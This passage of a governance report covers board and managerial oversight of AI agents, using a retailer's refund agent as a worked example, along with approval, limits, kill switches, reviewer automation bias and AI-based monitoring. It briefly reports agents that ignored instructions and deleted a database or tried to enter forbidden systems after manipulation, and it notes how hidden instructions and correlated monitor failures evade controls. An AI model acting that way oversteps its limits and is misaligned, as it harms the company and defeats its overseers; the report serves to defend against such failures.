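The sceptics are right that directors rarely lose, but a claim can be expensive without succeeding in court. Boeing's 2021 settlement came after a judge let that earlier claim proceed, and it changed how the board worked. Insurers have often paid for such settlements, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes, which reduces directors' personal risk. The duty gives boards a good reason to set up reporting on agents and to record what they did with it, but much less reason to make that reporting fast or accurate, because a sincere effort that fails is still a defense. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case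 that boards should keep records of how they investigated and followed up on problems. They know which records helped because their firm defended Boeing.

### When software writes the board's reports

Courts in the oversight cases have all assumed that people report to the board. In Teligent, McCormick could ask what the managers knew, what they told the directors and whether they had withheld anything, and their emails gave her some of the answers. Companies can now have a language model read an agent's logs and draft the summary that directors see. If the model leaves out a rising error rate that appears in the logs, nobody has decided to hide it. The directors did not know about it, so they did not consciously ignore a warning or act in bad faith, and the same may be true of the managers.

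Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. A language model is none of these people. If an officer checks a summary written by a model and presents it to the board, the directors are probably as well protected as they would be with any other officer's report. If nobody checks it, the directors would have to argue that the summary is a company record, and it is unclear whether a judge would agree.

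Machine reporting could also hurt directors, because software keeps far more complete records than people do. Shareholders who obtain those records may find an alert that the board received and nobody read. But a board that receives hundreds of alerts a month can answer that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," a line from Boeing's lawyers that Zurn quoted with approval.

The legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues that AI does not change the standard but does change the evidence directors use to show good faith. In Meson's summary, directors need not understand how a model produces its output, but they must make a sincere effort to validate and supervise the company's reliance on it. This is sensible but will be hard to do well. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that opaque AI systems complicate monitoring and the search for causes after an incident. Directors could at least require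 a named officer to vouch for each report and check a sample of it against the underlying logs.

### What investors ask for and what boards disclose

Investors mostly ask companies to explain their oversight. The 2026 guidelines from Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how large investors should vote at shareholder meetings, call on all companies that develop or use AI to disclose the board's role in overseeing it and how they keep directors "fully versed" in the subject, as quoted by Akin Gump. Under a policy introduced in 2025, Glass Lewis generally does not oppose directors over AI oversight unless poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders.

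The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' disclosures, received similar advice from its Investor Advisory Committee on December 4, 2025. The committee made a nonbinding recommendation that companies disclose how they define AI, how the board oversees its deployment (if it does), and how AI affects operations and customers, where those effects are material.

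Shareholders may soon have less power to press these requests. Headlines collected by the CLS Blue Sky Blog in November and December 2026 report a proposal to repeal Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put resolutions to a vote at a company's expense. They also report an SEC statement that investment advisers need not vote on every proxy. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis announced in 2025 that it would stop issuing its standard voting recommendations in 2027.

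Boards have still been adding AI to their formal responsibilities. The accounting firm EY reviewed 2025 filings by about 80 of the Fortune 100 and found that roughly two-fifths had made a board committee responsible for AI, up from about a tenth the year before. But when Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries in early 2025, about two-thirds said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and nearly a third said AI was not on the board's agenda. Meson also cites IBM research in which 63% of organizations either had no AI governance policy or were still developing one.

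These figures are old for a subject that changes so fast, and they cover AI in general. EY's sample consists of the largest American companies, which have the most lawyers, so it probably makes boards as a whole look better than they are. A committee's charter can also mention AI even if nobody sends the committee reports, and missing reports got Blue Bell's directors into trouble.

### Making one executive answerable

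Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, Delaware has also held officers to the oversight duty, but only within their own areas, and they are liable only for bad faith. McCormick dismissed Teligent's chief financial officer from the case partly because complying with FDA rules is not normally a financial officer's job. Where responsibility for AI agents is spread across technology, legal and business departments, each officer could say that someone else was responsible for a failure.

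Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, requires a firm to assign its important activities to named executives and write down what each is responsible for. Regulators must approve these executives in advance. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the responsible executive by showing that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't need to prove bad faith or rely on shareholders to bring a case.

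In April 2018 the bank TSB moved customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which failed and locked many of them out of banking services. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the risks of relying on the supplier that ran the platform. In Delaware, a Caremark claim against him would probably have failed, because trusting a supplier's assurances too readily would look like carelessness, which is not enough for such a claim. An executive responsible for agents that run on another company's model could easily make the same mistake.

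This kind of personal liability may also lead executives to protect themselves by collecting assurances and signatures instead of finding out how an agent behaves. Enforcement is slow too. The authority fined Abarca in April 2023, five years after the platform failed.

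## Approving an agent and setting its limits

An executive who answers for an agent needs to find out what it can do before it starts work. Banks have the longest experience of this, because their supervisors have long pressed them to test financial models before relying on them. But few companies publish their procedures. The Financial Stability Board describes the practices of several large banks but does not name them. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, reports that DBS and other financial firms in Singapore supplied case studies for a set of handbooks on AI risk. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists what one handbook covers, including a risk rating for each use of AI, reviews before and after deployment, and an inventory.

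### From a proposal to a working agent

The team that wants an agent first enters it in the inventory, a list of the AI systems the company runs, and names an owner. For the large retailer's refund agent, the entry would give its purpose, the version of the outside company's model it runs on, the tools it can use and the uses the company has ruled out. Some large banks keep this information in dedicated software that tracks approvals and shows which systems depend on each other, according to the Financial Stability Board, while some banks that use less AI use spreadsheets. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by the bank consultancy IBM Promontory, recommends that each agent have one owner who answers for its design, permissions and performance. This step should produce a dated entry and the owner's written acceptance, so that she knows she is responsible before anything goes wrong.

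Somebody then rates how much harm the agent could do. The Financial Stability Board separates an agent's importance to the business from its risk, because an agent with a trivial task may still have access to sensitive data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, makes a similar point in a framework it published for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC (2026) suggests rating agents by the consequences of failure, how much human oversight they have and how much authority the bank has given them, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

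Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the OCC's new name for AI, lists other factors a bank might consider, including whether it can reverse the agent's actions. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight for fast agents, since nobody may have time to stop them. The company should record one risk rating for the agent without safeguards and another with them, to show how much it relies on the safeguards. Someone outside the team should confirm both ratings, because a team in a hurry has a reason to underrate the risk.

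The third step sets limits on what the agent can access and spend. Security specialists recommend giving it only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The company has to enforce these limits in the systems the agent connects to, because an agent can ignore written instructions, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did. The Financial Stability Board suggests requiring one or two people to approve payments above a set amount, or denying agents direct access to payment systems.

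Suppose the retailer lets its agent pay refunds of up to $150 without human approval, and 5% of refunds are larger. Staff then have to check 30 refunds an hour. At three minutes each, this takes one or two people at any time, compared with 30 people to check every refund. The retailer also needs a limit per customer, or a fraudster could persuade the agent to pay a $600 claim in four parts. As evidence for this step, the team should export the agent's permissions from the payment and order systems, because a list they typed themselves would show only what they believe the agent can do.

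People who did not build the agent should then test it. IBM Promontory suggests checking whether it can delete sensitive data, whether it stops when a system denies it access, and how it handles contradictory information and hidden instructions. The testers also have to look at the steps the agent took, because it may pay the right refund but open ten other customers' records first.

The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and it should run enough tests for a pass to be good evidence. If the retailer wants an error rate below 0.5%, 50 tests without an error are weak evidence, because an agent that gets exactly 0.5% of claims wrong has a 78% chance of handling all 50 correctly (0.995^50). Its chance of handling 600 without an error is about 5%. Even 600 correct results don't show how the agent will handle kinds of claim that were missing from the test set, and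 dishonest customers will invent new ones. The company should keep dated records of the test cases, the results and the pass mark.

Tests are useful only if they can change the decision to approve a system. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing one. Testing showed that the new model did not consistently do better, and that its training data differed from the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

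An agent that passes can start work in stages. The retailer might first have it propose refunds for employees to pay, then let it pay refunds of up to $30 itself, and finally up to $150. Employees who see its proposals may get used to agreeing, so they should decide some claims before seeing its answer. At each stage the company should record the results and the name of the person who approved the move to the next.

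Finally, the company defines which changes require a new approval. The OCC's framework refers to a "material change", as Morrison Foerster explains, but teams will tend to regard their own changes as minor unless the company defines the term. The retailer's list might include a new model version, rewritten instructions, a new tool, a higher spending limit, a new country and a connection to another agent. The Financial Stability Board adds incidents, falling performance and a decision to use the system in critical operations. These changes don't all need the same scrutiny. The retailer could respond to a new model version by rerunning its 600 tests overnight, but it should repeat the whole procedure if the agent gains access to customers' bank details. Setting an expiry date for each approval, perhaps after a year, would catch some changes that nobody reported. The company should also log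 every change and keep old versions of the agent's instructions, so that it can go back to one that worked.

### Turning the board's risk appetite into limits

Authorities disagree about whether a board needs a separate risk appetite for AI. The Financial Stability Board wants boards to address AI explicitly when they set their risk appetite. The OCC tells examiners that banks don't have to define a separate one, since AI adds to existing risks such as operational and credit risk. IBM Promontory thinks a traditional risk appetite for AI is hard to write because there is no single exposure to measure. It suggests setting figures, such as error rates, within existing risk categories and sorting uses into permitted, restricted and prohibited.

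These positions are closer than they look. The retailer's board needs to decide how much the company can afford to lose through wrong refunds, whether people or software issue them. It doesn't need a number for "AI risk" to do that.

Suppose the board accepts a loss of up to $50,000 from a single incident. The managers first cap the agent's payments at $60,000 an hour, since it normally pays out $48,000. This would stop an agent that suddenly began paying far too much, but it would not have stopped the faulty update in the earlier example, which left the total unchanged but sent more of it to the wrong people. That fault cost $9,600 an hour and would have reached the board's limit in a little over five hours.

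The managers therefore need a time limit too. They could make the agent pause automatically whenever two hours pass without a reviewer checking a sample of its refunds. The same fault would then probably cost less than $20,000. But if every refund were wrong and nobody was checking, the agent would lose $50,000 in just over an hour. The managers would have to shorten the interval to one hour or tell the board that its limit doesn't cover this case. Working through the numbers like this shows directors which failures their limit would contain.

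Boards also have to decide on uses where money is not the main concern. The retailer's decisions might look like this:

| Task | Board's decision | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about an order | Permitted | Read that customer's orders, with no access to payments |
| Paying refunds | Restricted | Pay up to $150 a refund and $300 a customer each month |
| Closing an account for suspected fraud | Restricted | Write a recommendation for an employee, who decides |
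| Changing a supplier's bank details | Forbidden | Nothing, because it has no login for the supplier system |

A ban is easiest to enforce when the company can withhold the access the agent would need, as in the last row. Bans on "fully automated decisions" are much easier to evade, since a team can comply by having an employee click a button. The Financial Stability Board considers human oversight effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A board could write this into the ban by requiring, for example, that the employee see the customer's records and have time to read them.

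### Approving agents one by one or as a class

A company can review each deployment separately, or approve a class of agents in advance and let teams deploy any agent that stays within fixed limits. Separate review lets someone notice when an agent has two permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. It also creates queues, such as the 96 proposals still waiting after a year in the earlier example.

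Some banks have begun to approve agents for reuse. The Financial Stability Board reports that banks with reusable agents sometimes record permitted uses and known risks for each agent, as well as for each task. The more mature organizations "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries, so that another team can use it without starting from scratch. Each agent still has to be reviewed, but only once, however many teams use it. A company could go further and approve a whole category of agents, such as those that read public documents and write internal summaries.

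Suppose that 12 of the 20 agents proposed each month fit an approved class. The reviewers, who can handle 12 a month, then receive only eight, and 58 of the 96 waiting proposals can go ahead immediately. The reviewers can use their spare capacity to clear the other 38 in about ten months. They can also spend longer on agents that could do serious harm.

The main objection to class approval is that one mistake in the limits affects every agent in the class. If the limits allow agents to email customers and nobody considered what a hidden instruction could make them send, perhaps 40 agents have the same weakness. Per-agent limits also don't cap the total. Forty agents that may each spend $2,000 a day can together spend $80,000 a day, and a faulty model update could affect all of them at once. Separate approval wouldn't prevent such an update, but reviewers who see each proposal have more chances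 to notice how much depends on one model.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the two methods perform. It is probably best to approve agents as a class when their worst possible action would cost little and could be reversed, and to approve them separately when they can move large sums, delete records or make important decisions about people. This fits the Financial Stability Board's advice to use streamlined processes for low-risk uses and rigorous ones for high-risk uses. The company should test the limits of a class more rigorously than it would test any single agent in it, and it should cap the number of agents and their combined spending. It also has to check that each agent fits the class, because teams will have a strong incentive to describe their agents as if they do.

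### Model risk management and agents

Banks already use a similar procedure, called model risk management, for their financial models. They list, test, approve and re-check the models they rely on, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Validators, who should be independent enough to be objective, examine whether the method makes sense and compare the model's results with what happened. The bank then monitors the model while it is in use.

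This works well for a typical credit model, which takes the same facts about every borrower, produces one number, and stays the same until the bank changes it. A validator can run it on old loans and compare its scores with which borrowers defaulted. If it performed well on those loans and the economy hasn't changed much, the bank has good reason to trust it next month.

US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that the old guidance had been applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. The new text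 is shorter and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the current guidance in a footnote, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Agents would have fitted the text poorly anyway, because the agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, while the refund agent's main output is a payment. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in *American Banker*, argues that bankers themselves now have to sort out many concerns about agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*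 (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap for national banks but adds no binding requirements. As Morrison Foerster describes it, some principles of model risk management may be useful for agents, but banks can adapt how often and how independently they carry out the work. They can take into account that a system may give different answers to the same question, or that its provider may update it continuously.

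IBM Promontory argues that the approach assumes models are fairly static and self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs. Agents break that assumption in at least three ways.

The provider may change the model without adequate notice, in which case the retailer's 600 clean tests were run on a model that is no longer in use. IBM Promontory recommends contracts that impose obligations on providers when they update a model, and testing whether the agent still works afterwards. The retailer could also run a fixed set of test claims every night and investigate if the answers change.

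The agent may gain tools. If a developer connects the refund agent to the email system, its accuracy on refunds stays the same, but the agent can now send customer records to strangers. A validator who tests only the model would miss this new risk.

Agents may also affect each other. For example, the refund agent might pay whenever the delivery agent has marked a parcel as lost, while the delivery agent marks a parcel as lost whenever the company has refunded it. Each agent passes its own tests, but together they can turn one mistaken entry into a payment that both sets of records support. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggests testing how agents interact before and after deployment.

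IBM Promontory, which sells advice on this subject, slightly overstates the break between existing model guidance and what agents require. The Federal Reserve already asks banks to monitor models after approval, understand models they buy from vendors, and consider how models depend on each other. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to force changes. All of this would help with agents. The larger problem is that a bank that records its approval under the model's name may miss changes to the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, which also affect its behavior.

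### How approval fails

Employees can bypass the approval procedure by using unapproved tools, often called shadow AI. An analyst might install an agent as a browser extension and give it access to her work email because it saves her an hour a day. The company can look for such agents in expense claims, network traffic and the list of outside programs that hold access tokens. Good figures on shadow AI are scarce because employees rarely register unapproved tools.

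A company can estimate how many unapproved agents it has missed by running two separate searches. Suppose a search of expense claims finds 40 unapproved agents and a search of access tokens finds 50, with 20 agents on both lists. The second search found half of the agents from the first, so it probably finds about half of all unapproved agents. This suggests there are about 100, of which the company has found 70. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but both would probably miss an agent that costs nothing and runs on a personal laptop, so the true number is likely to be higher.

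The inventory can also miss agents inside software the company bought legitimately. A supplier may add an agent to a customer service program that the company approved two years earlier. No team proposed a new system, so nobody filled in a form. The clearest sign is a feature that appears in the supplier's release notes or on an invoice but not in the inventory. The company can require suppliers to announce such features and leave them switched off until the company approves them.

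Approval committees can fail by saying yes to everything. A committee that considers 12 proposals in a two-hour meeting has ten minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the test results. A careful committee may still reject few proposals, because teams may withdraw or fix weak ones beforehand. It is more worrying if the committee also never lowers a spending limit, removes a permission or asks for another test. The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating employees who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and a company could examine its committees in the same way. The company could also submit a proposal with a deliberate flaw, such as a refund agent with permission to delete orders, to see whether anyone objects.

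When approval committees are slow, teams find ways around them. They may split one agent into three so that each qualifies for a lower risk tier, or keep calling an agent a pilot after it has served customers for a year. Punishing these teams may reduce the number of unapproved agents the company finds, but it also gives people a reason to hide their agents better. A fast approval route for low-risk agents is more likely to get teams to disclose them. Some financial firms restrict employees to specified AI tools on prescribed platforms, which works better if the tools are good enough that people want to use them.

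Urgent exceptions are harder to judge because some are justified. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete, if it tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. A company that applies the same idea to agents should count its exceptions and give each one an end date. An agent that has not passed the full review by that date should automatically lose its access.

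## Supervising an agent while it runs

Even an agent that has passed every test needs people who can notice when it goes wrong and stop it. The Financial Stability Board set out six forms of human oversight in its June 2026 draft. On October 15 it published the final version, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes as 12 voluntary practices. The final version is stricter about agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

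It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A good record therefore justifies less trust in an agent than in an employee. A manager who has watched an employee handle 500 refunds sensibly can expect her to handle the next one sensibly, or at least to ask for help, but an agent with the same record may still do something no employee would think of.

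### Six forms of human oversight

The table lists the Financial Stability Board's six forms. The last three columns are inferences from how each one works.

| Form | What people do | What it catches | Cost in speed | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Any error the reviewer can recognize | The agent waits for a person every time | Decisions arrive faster than people can read them |
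| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that watches the agent | Errors and changes in behavior that the monitoring AI can recognize | Almost none until an alert | The monitoring AI misses the fault or raises too many alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Lasting faults, and cases the software marks as difficult | Almost none for routine cases | The harm is complete before anyone looks |
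| Human-in-command | Decide how much the agent may do alone and set its boundaries | Uses that are too dangerous to allow | None for each action, but changing the boundaries may take weeks | The agent does harm within its boundaries |
| Kill switch | Halt the agent or cut back what it may do | Nothing by itself, but it limits the loss once somebody notices a fault | Work stops or slows | Nobody notices, or nobody dares to use it |
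| Contestability | Let affected people appeal | Errors that hurt someone who knows about them | None until an appeal | The person doesn't know, gives up or gains from the error |

Human-on-the-loop oversight often relies on software to recognize difficult cases. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts an employee when it detects frustration. Another common trigger is a low confidence score, the system's estimate that it may be wrong. These triggers work when a case is unusual in a way the system can detect. They may be useless against the retailer's faulty update, because an agent that has misread the returns policy can assign wrong refunds the same confidence scores it gave correct ones.

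The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that the draft points mainly to human-in-command for agents, because approving decisions one at a time doesn't scale. But people who set an agent's boundaries and then return to other work won't notice a fault that stays within those boundaries. A company that chooses human-in-command also needs at least one of the other forms of oversight.

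Deciding to use a kill switch can be hard. If the retailer halts its refund agent, 600 more customers start waiting every hour, and keeping up with them would take 30 employees. A duty manager who knows this may hesitate, and every ten minutes of delay after the faulty update costs $1,600. The Financial Stability Board's definition of a kill switch also includes partial measures, in which a system gradually hands work back to people. The retailer could cut the agent's limit to $30 a refund while it investigates, or let the agent propose refunds without paying them. Both options require employees who still know how to decide a claim. DIGIT notes that the final guidance lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, and a firm that has automated refunds for three years may have few people ready to take over.

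The switch that stops an agent should cut its access to the payment system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurer in which people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. If it has paid a refund but not yet marked the claim as settled, it may pay again when it restarts, so somebody has to compare the payment and claim records before restarting it.

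Letting customers contest an agent's decisions exposes some kinds of error more than others. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses has good reason to appeal, but one who receives money she wasn't owed will probably keep quiet. If the retailer judged its agent by appeals alone, it would see only the refusals. It might then loosen the agent's instructions, and the drop in appeals would look like an improvement even though the retailer was paying more false claims.

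### Choosing what people check

In the earlier example, the retailer's staff approved every refund above $150, which meant 30 checks an hour. Suppose 2% of refunds exceed $500. If the retailer raises the threshold to $500, staff have only 12 refunds an hour to approve. At three minutes each, one reviewer can check them in 36 minutes. They are worth at least $6,000 of the $48,000 the agent pays out each hour, so checking 2% of refunds covers at least an eighth of the money.

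The agent still pays out most of the money without a check. After the faulty update, it loses $9,600 an hour. If the errors affect large and small refunds equally, even a reviewer who catches every error they see might prevent only $1,200 of that hourly loss. A customer who learns about the threshold can also avoid review by claiming $499.

The $60,000 hourly cap guards against a different fault, a sudden surge in refunds. If the agent began paying out ten times the usual amount, it would reach the cap in seven and a half minutes. But the cap is only 25% above normal volume, so a rush of honest returns after Christmas would trigger it too, and managers who have to override it every January may get used to doing so. They could raise the cap in advance for busy weeks. Since the cap doesn't catch wrong refunds at normal volume, the retailer also has to check a random sample for errors.

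The reviewer who approves large refunds has 24 minutes an hour left for these checks, enough to check eight refunds instead of the 20 in the earlier example. If the retailer still halts the agent when she finds two errors in the same hour, her chance of catching the 20% fault in the first full hour drops from 93% to about 50%. She would take about two hours on average to catch it, which may be acceptable.

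Smaller faults are a bigger problem because they take longer to detect. If the update had raised the error rate only to 2%, the reviewer would need about 97 hours on average to detect the fault with eight checks an hour, compared with 17 hours with 20. The retailer would lose about $93,000 instead of $16,000. Adding a second reviewer around the clock at $30 an hour would cost $720 a day, which would save money overall if such a fault occurred more than about once every three and a half months. The retailer could also get more from the first reviewer's work by adding up the errors she finds over a whole day, since four errors in a day suggest a problem even if no single hour contains two.

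These methods all have people check refunds. A company can sometimes have them check rules instead, which have a wider effect. At the large bank described earlier, a fraud agent proposes rules, and analysts must approve each one before ordinary software applies it to later transactions. This is human-in-the-loop oversight, because every decision the agent makes needs approval, but it doesn't delay payments. The bank built the system in-house in three months, according to The Asian Banker. Its fraud losses have fallen, though other measures may have contributed.

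A rule is also easier to review than a stream of actions. It stays the same after the analyst has read it, and the bank can run it on last month's payments to see which ones it would have blocked. But the analyst has to be more careful, because one mistake in a rule can affect many payments. At a bank that handles ten million legitimate payments a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of them would block 1,000 a day.

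The retailer could copy part of this. Its agent might find that almost every claim under $20 from a customer with no earlier refunds is honest, and propose a rule to pay such claims. An employee could test the rule on old claims and approve it once. But the retailer adopted the agent to handle complaints that no rule covers, and it would still have to supervise those refunds individually.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

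Financial firms had to control fast software long before AI agents existed. There is an unusually complete public record of one firm's failure to control its software. The firm was Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which the company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

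In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the program. The new software used the same internal signal that had once switched the old program on.

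Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server repeatedly sent out orders for the same customers. Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when volumes were high.

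Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. In that time it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades and built up unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on market access.

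The account where Knight's unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit that could have helped, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that would stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. Knight knew how to make such a connection, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

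Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

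These provisions don't mention a kill switch, but the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt its order system when it behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, draws other brokers' attention to this kind of control. European rules are more explicit. Since 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders.

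### What the comparison can teach, and where it fails

The retailer can copy much of this directly, because refunds are also money that software sends out quickly. It can enforce its cap in the payment system before the money leaves, so nobody has to watch. It can have a second person confirm that an update reached every server. It can also write down who may stop the agent, and tell them to stop it first and look for the cause afterwards. Knight's staff looked for the cause first, which is natural for engineers who have no other instructions.

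Trading limits work well because every order has a price and a quantity, which a simple program can compare with a limit almost instantly. Many of an agent's actions have no such number. A company can cap the emails its agent sends at 100 an hour, but the cap won't stop the agent from emailing a customer's medical records to a stranger. A simple program also can't tell whether a message promises the customer something the company doesn't offer. Knight could also sell the shares it had mistakenly bought, though at a terrible price, while the company in the Swedish television case may have had no way to recover its edited season.

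Companies can partly fill this gap by comparing what the agent did with what it was supposed to achieve. In the foreword to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), Bryan Zhang asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. Knight's system, for example, was allowed to send orders, but it kept sending them for customers whose orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the system sending them. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the error without judging whether any individual order looked strange.

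The retailer could require each refund to match one order and one open complaint, and to be no more than the customer paid. These checks would catch duplicate and inflated refunds, but not a customer who lies about a broken lamp, because the refund would still match the records. For agents whose tasks are harder to measure, the Financial Stability Board suggests watching which tools and data they use, since an agent that opens far more customer records than its task needs may be going wrong. Deciding whether it needed those records still takes judgment, which companies usually ask people to provide.

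### Reviewers who approve by habit

Human judgment becomes less reliable when the software is usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

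Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This may be partly because people who almost always answer "no" learn to answer quickly.

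The retailer's reviewer works under conditions similar to those in the two experiments, although neither involved AI agents or refunds, and her order records are firmer evidence than the shadow a radiologist looks at. She approves 12 large refunds an hour, of which 0.5% are wrong in normal operation, so she will see a wrong one about once every 17 hours, or roughly every second working day. She is unlikely to read the last refund of the afternoon as carefully as the first one of the morning.

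A reviewer's approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether she is careless. She sees 96 refunds in an eight-hour shift, and at the normal error rate of 0.5% there is a 62% chance that all of them are correct (0.995^96). A perfect reviewer would therefore approve everything on most days, as would someone who approves claims without reading them.

The retailer can tell them apart by planting errors. It might add five deliberately wrong refunds to each shift, with a safeguard that stops them from being paid. After 20 shifts the reviewer has seen 100 planted errors, and if she has caught 70, she probably misses about 30% of similar real errors. Seeing errors more often should also help her stay alert. But the method measures only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and it takes up some of her time. How long she spends on each refund is a signal that is easier to collect. If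 she approves a refund in ten seconds when the review should take three minutes, she is probably not checking the order history.

Companies can also change what they reward. Reviewers who are paid by the number of refunds they process will approve them quickly. The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring the quality of reviewers' decisions and having people who didn't design an agent monitor it. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but having a reviewer present doesn't ensure that they will notice problems.

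### Letting AI monitor AI

Software can check every step an agent takes without tiring. The Financial Stability Board expects AI-in-the-loop oversight to become warranted as firms use more AI, and accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring. Longer tasks add to the pressure to automate monitoring. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours, though he considered longer-running ones not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were trying out AI that assesses other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge".

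Suppose a second model reads every refund and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. In a normal hour it flags about three wrong refunds and six correct ones, which a reviewer can check in 27 minutes. The retailer then catches most of its errors for a small fraction of the cost of 30 full-time reviewers. After the faulty update, the number of flags jumps to about 113 an hour. That is too many for the reviewer to check, but the jump is itself a reason to stop the agent within minutes.

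This calculation assumes that the monitor and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose instead that both run on the same company's model, and that a model update causes both to misread the returns policy in the same way. The monitor then approves the new wrong refunds. It flags only the few errors it would have caught before, along with some correct refunds. The number of flags would fall from about nine an hour to seven or eight, which would look like a slight improvement while the retailer lost $9,600 an hour.

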